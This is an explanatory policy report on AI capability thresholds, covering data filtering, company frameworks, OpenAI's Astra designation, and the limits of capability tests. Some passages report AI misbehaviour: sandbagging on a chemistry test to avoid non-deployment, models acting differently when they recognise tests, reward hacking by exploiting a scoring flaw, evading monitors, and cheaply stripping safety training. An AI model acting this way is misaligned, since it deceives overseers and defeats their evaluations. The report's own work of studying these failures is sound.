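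In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of models from the start of training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set, while the two-stage version used a small language model to select which ones to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

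Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the excluded subjects. It also made them substantially resistant to learning those subjects later, even after 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models protected after training could withstand less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

The resistance is less impressive when measured in compute. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or three and a half hours on a single H100 at its rated speed. An attacker with a suitable collection of text could use much more compute than that. Filtering probably helps most against people who lack the text or the skill to use it.

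Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with supplied information. The researchers also measured dangerous knowledge only indirectly, using exam-style questions about related biology rather than laboratory work.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing knowledge fully explains a filtered model's resistance to relearning. A simple rescaling of some of the unfiltered model's internal numbers left its answers unchanged but made it slower to relearn than the filtered one. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat slow relearning as proof that a model is safe. The result covers only particular attacks with limited training, and it doesn't show that filtering is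 useless.

Developers can also do more during pretraining than filter data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with 1 billion parameters. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in, so nobody yet knows how well this works for weapons-related knowledge.

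A model trained on filtered data can still recognise a dangerous subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained with individual tokens excluded instead of whole documents. These models could still identify the subject and were easier to train to refuse questions about it. Filtering whole documents made refusal training harder.

### The viral genomes missing from Evo 2

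Evo 2, an open-weight model released by the Arc Institute in February 2025, predicts and generates DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. The model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22% of the EU's threshold.

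Later tests suggest that the exclusion is fairly easy to undo. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting sequences from other human viruses. It also gained a modest ability to recognise mutations that help the Covid-19 virus evade immunity (0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), although that virus wasn't in the fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues (2025) also found that fine-tuning biological models could quickly restore some excluded knowledge.

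This looks worse than the result for *Deep Ignorance*, although the tests measured different things. One likely reason is that the genomes in Evo 2's training data have a lot in common with those left out. Viral genomes are also short, and many are in public databases. Leaving viral genomes out still makes the model less dangerous in the hands of users who lack the skill to fine-tune it.

### Which data rules apply at any scale

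The EU requires a training-data summary even for open-weight general-purpose models. Under a template from July 2025, providers must name the main public datasets, list the most heavily used web domains, and describe any licensed, user or synthetic data. They must also name other general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic data for them. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while older ones have until August 2027.

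California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has no compute or revenue threshold. It covers generative AI made available to Californians since 2022, including systems that a developer has substantially changed by fine-tuning. The developer must publish a summary of the data's sources and purpose, and state whether it includes personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. The law has exceptions for security, aviation and national defence. It would probably cover Evo 2, but the EU's requirement to publish a training-data summary probably wouldn't, because a DNA model isn't general-purpose.

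| Rule | What it covers | Does training compute matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | General-purpose models | Somewhat, through the 10^23 FLOP indicator |
| California AB 2013 | Most generative AI offered to Californians | No |
| EU data duties for high-risk systems, not yet in force | AI for listed uses, such as hiring | No |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposal) | Access to hazardous biological data | No |

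These summaries would help people trace models trained on a dataset like LAION-5B or on the output of a faulty teacher model, but would do little to expose 250 poisoned documents scattered across the web. Neither law requires developers to filter out dangerous biology, and both summaries are due when a model reaches the public, which is too late to change what it learned. The EU's duties for high-risk systems go further, requiring developers to examine their data and, where appropriate, guard against poisoning. These duties depend on a system's intended use, so they usually won't cover a small biological design tool.

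Another option is to control the data itself. In February 2026, researchers including Doni Bloomfield and Jassi Pannu proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*. Most biological data would stay open, but the most hazardous kinds, such as measurements of how mutations make a virus more transmissible, would be subject to increasingly strict access controls. The controls would apply to someone training a tiny model as much as to a frontier company. They would work best for data that scientists haven't yet published, because nobody can recall the viral genomes already in public databases.

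## How does a capability threshold work?

To set a capability threshold, someone has to decide in advance which abilities matter, how to test for them and what a developer must do when a model has them. Developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it, though data controls can keep some dangerous knowledge out.

### From a feared harm to a test

Setting a capability threshold starts with identifying a harm and the people who might cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, deals with "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to a harm that severe and if tests can closely measure the danger. The harm must also be new, meaning people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of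 about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

These conditions exclude sexual images made with AI, even though they do grave harm to each victim. Because the conditions require tests, they also exclude dangers that nobody can yet measure well. Advocates of a fixed compute limit think the worst surprises will come from those dangers. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for some of them, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

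The designer then has to name the ability that would make the harm possible. At OpenAI's High level for biology, a model can give a "novice" with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Changing any part of that definition would move the threshold. The Critical level replaces the novice with an expert and the known threat with a new and highly dangerous one. A model also reaches Critical if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, using connected laboratory equipment.

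Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a terrorist build a weapon, so testers use substitutes. For biology, these include exam questions and laboratory problems. For hacking, they include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. The test's designer has to argue that success on the substitute indicates the real ability, since a model that succeeds at capture-the-flag may still fail against a company whose staff are watching for intruders. The designer also has to choose the score that counts as crossing the threshold.

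### A margin for error

A model can cross a threshold between two rounds of tests, and testers can fail to bring out its best performance. Designers can allow for both problems by setting a warning level below the threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, for example, are meant to flag a model before it could reach the dangerous level and before the next tests are due.

Ignoring errors in the tests themselves, the margin should be at least

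m = r × (t₁ + t₂)

where m is the margin in test points, r is how fast scores are rising, t₁ is the time between tests and t₂ is the time needed to get safeguards ready. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives two scores on a capture-the-flag exercise: 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That is a rise of 49 points in three months, or about 16 a month. A developer that tested monthly and needed two months to prepare would have to start when a model was 49 points below the threshold. Two scores from different models are a poor basis for a trend, but they suggest that a safe margin could take up half the scale. Many of the models it flagged would be nowhere near dangerous.

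OpenAI took a different approach in December 2025, when it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A developer that plans this way needs evidence that a model is below the threshold before leaving the safeguards off.

### Who judges, and what follows

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. Top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that such self-assessment is fast but not independently verified. Thresholds written into law have more authority, but they are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain would have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, do the assessment.

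The response also has to suit how the developer releases the model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open-weight Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. A threshold that calls for better refusals therefore achieves very little for an open-weight developer, and the only effective response may be to withhold the weights.

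The response to crossing a threshold needs a clear standard for what is adequate, just as the capability test does. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, says that OpenAI's safeguards against misuse point in sensible directions but leave it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. If the company can decide how much is enough after a model crosses the threshold, defining the threshold precisely won't constrain the company much.

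### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives examples of risk thresholds from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

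A risk threshold is closer to what people care about. It also makes a developer state, before it has a valuable product waiting for release, how much danger it accepts. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to make its estimates low. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which companies would then rely on for most decisions.

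A made-up example shows how that could work. Suppose n groups a year try to carry out a certain attack, each with probability p₀ of succeeding without the model and p₁ with its help. If a share s of them get past the developer's safeguards, the model adds this many successful attacks a year:

R = n × s × (p₁ − p₀)

If a government will accept at most one additional attack a century, R, the expected number of additional attacks a year, can't exceed 0.01. With 20 groups and no safeguards, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. If safeguards stop nine groups in ten, that limit rises to 0.5 percentage points. The designer then asks experts which abilities would raise a group's chance by the allowed amount, and sets the capability threshold at those abilities.

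Nobody knows n or p₁ nearly precisely enough for this exercise, but it is still useful because it makes explicit the assumptions behind a phrase such as "meaningful help". It also shows why a capability threshold can't settle whether a release is acceptable, because the same ability can carry very different risks depending on the safeguards and on how many people want to misuse it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body for leading developers, calls capability thresholds an effective compromise for now, because capabilities are more closely tied to risk than training compute is and are easier to measure than risk itself. The brief also describes Meta's variant, which starts from intolerable outcomes and tests whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them.

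### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds. The table closely follows each company's wording. The OpenAI rows come from its April 2025 framework, which the company applied to Astra, and the Google DeepMind row comes from its September 2025 framework. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for two levels of chemical and biological danger.

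| Threshold | What the model can do | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls, and safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and safeguards during development |
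| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on weapons-related requests, and protection of the weights against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help expert-backed teams to produce weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19 | A published assessment of the risk and stronger protections, but no automatic pause |
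| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Provide enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Security measures, and a safety case before release |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Their wording is the closest of the three to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. This makes the aim clear but requires more judgment from the assessor, who has to estimate how many attacks a model would add. OpenAI instead describes tasks, which someone can at least try to demonstrate. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, the High level for cyber is still vague, the Critical level is "extremely high", and a model might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automated their work.

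The companies also disagree about when AI research by AI becomes dangerous. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. Anthropic's criterion is, roughly, whether models could compress two years of AI progress into one. Google DeepMind's highest level in this area applies when a model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. A model that tripled the pace of research would meet Anthropic's criterion but might meet neither of the others. A government that wanted a common rule couldn't simply use the level each company had reached under its own definitions.

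### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions in 2026 show how a company applies these definitions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. On 5 February 2026, the company released its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as High. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. Chief executive Sam Altman nevertheless described it as the first model that "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026).

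The designation changed how the product worked. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and limited its advanced abilities to trusted users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and passed high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. The threshold didn't obviously prevent or delay the release.

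Six months later, OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty about the next level up, Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached that level. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

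OpenAI did not announce a complete halt. In February, it had applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out High capability. In August, when it could not rule out Critical capability, it imposed stricter controls but continued some of Astra's development. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI's rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate standards. But OpenAI writes those standards itself, so it also controls how long a halt lasts.

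OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the delays and extra computation involved. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. OpenAI had also paused some training because of a July security incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident, so the threshold alone doesn't explain all the paused work.

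On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, this time with positive evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

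This evidence fits the definition of Critical much better than a benchmark score would, although OpenAI gathered and assessed it. The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the post describes one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI still had to use judgement.

The same post comes close to stating what a Critical safeguard must achieve. It must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against well-protected targets, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection may catch the rest, but OpenAI gave no number for "robustly", so an outsider can't tell what refusal rate would have been too low.

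OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with its advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged that this limit would also hinder people trying to repair vulnerable systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The greater ability that triggered the safeguards also weakened one of them, monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

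### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now expects to delay development over a serious risk of catastrophe only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

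Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The company had hoped its thresholds would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had done less than it expected. It also argued that it was often unsure after testing whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest planned security without government help.

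Critics objected less to Anthropic's account of competition than to its conclusion. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. The new condition also removes the commitment to pause when rivals are close behind, which is when pausing is most expensive and a company most needs the commitment.

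OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder version of the same exception. It lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided the company announces the change and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

Anthropic kept its triggers but weakened its response to them. It still tests for CB-1, CB-2 and automated research, and the results affect which protections it uses. Voluntary thresholds therefore seem able to make companies look for dangers and spend money on safeguards, but they give little reason to expect any company to stop. Legislation has done little to change this so far. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, but it still bases its decisions on its own framework.

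### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider:

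- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training, or stand-ins such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its adaptability and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
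- the number of registered end users

Only some of the criteria in Annex XIII concern ability. The annex sets no passing score and names no particular attack or weapon, so the Commission has to weigh the list as a whole. This flexibility could allow the rule to cover a cheaply trained model that performs like a frontier one. Although the annex mentions biological sequences, the rule doesn't cover narrow biological design tools, because they aren't general-purpose models.

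This standard is also relative, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The leading models would qualify even if they were all harmless. A dangerous model could stop qualifying once newer models overtook it, even though it would be no less dangerous.

Designation brings the same duties as crossing 10^25 FLOP, and these do not include an automatic pause. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026, so there is little practice to judge the criteria by.

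### The classified American benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Section 3 directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the NSA's director makes the designation.

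Developers of covered models can choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. The order does not create a licence or give the government power to block a release.

Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the order's instruction to the NSA and notes that only the access is voluntary. Agencies can assess any model, and they inform its developer of the result "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to label its model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements.

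Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on it, and publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmark and threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Six days after that deadline, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra, but its announcement didn't mention the order or a designation. Because the test is classified and the results may stay private, the public has no reliable way to follow how the government applies the rule.

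### A proposal for shared thresholds

Each company's thresholds bind only that company, and OpenAI has complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, proposes common capability thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one.

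OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, L:

perplexity = e^L

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so it is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among seven or eight options. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

The proposed loss threshold falls somewhere between a compute threshold and a capability threshold. Scaling laws predict loss, so a developer could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the threshold. Unlike a compute figure, loss also reflects better algorithms and data. But it doesn't show whether a model can do a particular kind of harm, such as breaking into a browser or helping to make a pathogen, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations as well.

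Perplexity also misses some of the gains that made compute a poor guide. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published its own models' figures to encourage a shared measure, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

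For the first threshold, OpenAI's proposal would mainly require developers to show that they can still monitor the model. That is demanding after Astra, and it could delay OpenAI's own next model. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.

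## Can capability be measured well enough to trigger a rule?

A capability threshold works only if testers can tell whether a model has crossed it, and often they can't. They may run too few trials or fail to bring out a model's full ability. Some models recognise when they are being tested, tests become too easy for the best models, and a high score may not translate into real-world harm. OpenAI's proposal to base thresholds largely on perplexity would avoid some of these problems by measuring something more general, but perplexity misses much of what makes recent models capable.

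### Too few trials

A model that can do something dangerous one time in ten may well fail every attempt in a short test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no successes about 35% of the time, while an attacker who makes 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

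A tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the model succeeds 10% of the time, and 299 if it succeeds 1% of the time. Running 299 attempts is practical for exam questions but not for long tasks. Each attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack can use up to 100 million tokens, so 299 attempts could use about 30 billion.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and its later version in 6 of 10. If both had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Only the later version completed the second simulation, which is further evidence that it had improved.

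One fix is to measure partial progress. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind split a long task into milestones, estimated the chance of passing each, and multiplied the results. A model that passes each of three milestones half the time has an estimated 12.5% chance of finishing, and testers can measure a 50% chance with far fewer attempts than a 12.5% one. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, checked this method the same year. They found that it reduced random error but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, so a safety test that relied on it could miss a dangerous capability.

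A rule could instead make the developer bear the cost of the uncertainty. After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate still consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all of ten independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%. If it fails all of a hundred, the limit is 3%. If a rule required developers to show at this confidence level that the success rate was below 5%, they would need 59 attempts without a success. A company could save money by testing less, but it would then have to apply the safeguards.

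### Weak elicitation

More attempts don't help if every attempt uses a poor set-up. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that the usual benchmark tables leave out how long a model is allowed to think. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's token limit, so its score applies to that limit and the tools it had. An attacker with more money might get a better result.

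A capability threshold has to specify how much computation the model may use as well as a score. Testers can plot performance against computation and read off the score at the amount a plausible attacker could use. They can also fine-tune the model on the task, which matters most if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team built models that hid some of their abilities, and another tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought back the hidden performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so the second team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. This is a minor drawback for a capability threshold, because the regulator needs to know what a model can do more than why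 it did worse at first.

### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen this idea, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and might not carry over to ordinary use.

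This is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a capability test must also hold back for the result to be wrong. But in one scenario from the same research, o3 deliberately answered some questions on a chemistry test wrongly after reading that the company wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. A legal threshold would create the same incentive for any model that had learned about the law and wanted to avoid its consequences.

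Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave them a mix of transcripts from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. Proposed fixes include suppressing these signals and building tests from records of real use.

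Recent results are harder to interpret. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) lists automated misalignment scores for four newer Claude models. The scores fall as model size increases, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that growing awareness of testing complicates the comparison. The larger models may be better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked. That reasoning will therefore be less informative to testers who search it for signs that the model suspects a test.

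### Tests that models outgrow

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they counted as successes. Cheating included exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

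Neither scoring rule is clearly right, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below it under one rule and far above it under the other, so whoever chose the scoring rule would in effect decide whether the model met the threshold.

The range is so wide partly because METR is running out of hard tasks. It fits a curve to a model's results, which has roughly this form:

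P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, h is longer than those tasks, and small changes in the results change it greatly. If b is 0.5, for instance, a model that completes 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 36 hours, while one that completes 80% has a horizon of 256 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

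Evaluators could write longer tasks and have people read the transcripts for cheating, but both are slow and expensive. When a test becomes too easy to measure a model's capability, a regulator could also treat the threshold as crossed until the developer produces a harder test that the model fails. This would apply the rule to some harmless models, but it would give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

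The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may tell us only which of two models is better, not by how much. A regulator can apply a threshold with a ranking alone, but needs a rate of progress to forecast capability and set a safety margin below the threshold. That rate means little if a ten-point gain at the top of the scale reflects a larger improvement than one at the bottom.

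### Tests that don't match the harm

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a rare direct test of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic material.

The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, completing the core sequence of tasks. Four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible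 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Models of that period already did well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that such scores can overstate the practical help a model gives. It is much weaker evidence that the help was negligible, because so few people finished that even a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone undetected. A trial would need roughly 640 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

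Trials are also slow. Participants did the laboratory work between June and August 2025, and by the time the results came out, companies had released several newer models. A regulator couldn't wait that long for each model, but it could fund an occasional large trial to learn how scores on cheap tests relate to success in the laboratory, then use the cheap tests in between.

Most of the other faults in capability tests make a model's failure at a task weaker evidence than its success. A model that breaks out of a real browser clearly has that capability, but one that fails ten times might have succeeded with more attempts, more computation or an incentive to do so. Capability tests are therefore good enough to justify imposing safeguards on a model, at least where the test closely resembles the harm, but they are a poor basis for declaring that it needs none.

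### The case for perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks developers should also track perplexity, which he considers more basic than any particular skill. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and later training as drawing it out for particular uses. Benchmarks go out of date within a few generations of models, but OpenAI has measured perplexity throughout, and Pachocki expects it to stay informative.

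Perplexity is based on cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty a model receives for its predictions:

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, L, is 0.77. L is also called log-perplexity, and e^L is the perplexity, which here is about 2.2.

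OpenAI calculates L on text that it keeps out of the training data. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, this is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. Pachocki links the scores to these abilities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Converse fluently |
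| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Use step-by-step reasoning productively |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce new results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look small, but each score is an average over many tokens, most of which are presumably easy to predict. OpenAI gave its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before results suddenly started to arrive. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, with models finding better pretraining methods faster than researchers can improve monitoring. He expects more such abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and admits that perhaps nobody is testing for them.

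The table doesn't show that lower perplexity caused each new ability, because, as thezvi points out, almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. thezvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could know that a model would reach a score of 0.69 and still not know whether to prepare for skill in chemistry or in hacking.

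### The proposed limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. After such an advance, developers would set the next limit. He also proposes that they agree on how to test the models expected at 0.68 to 0.70, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses one.

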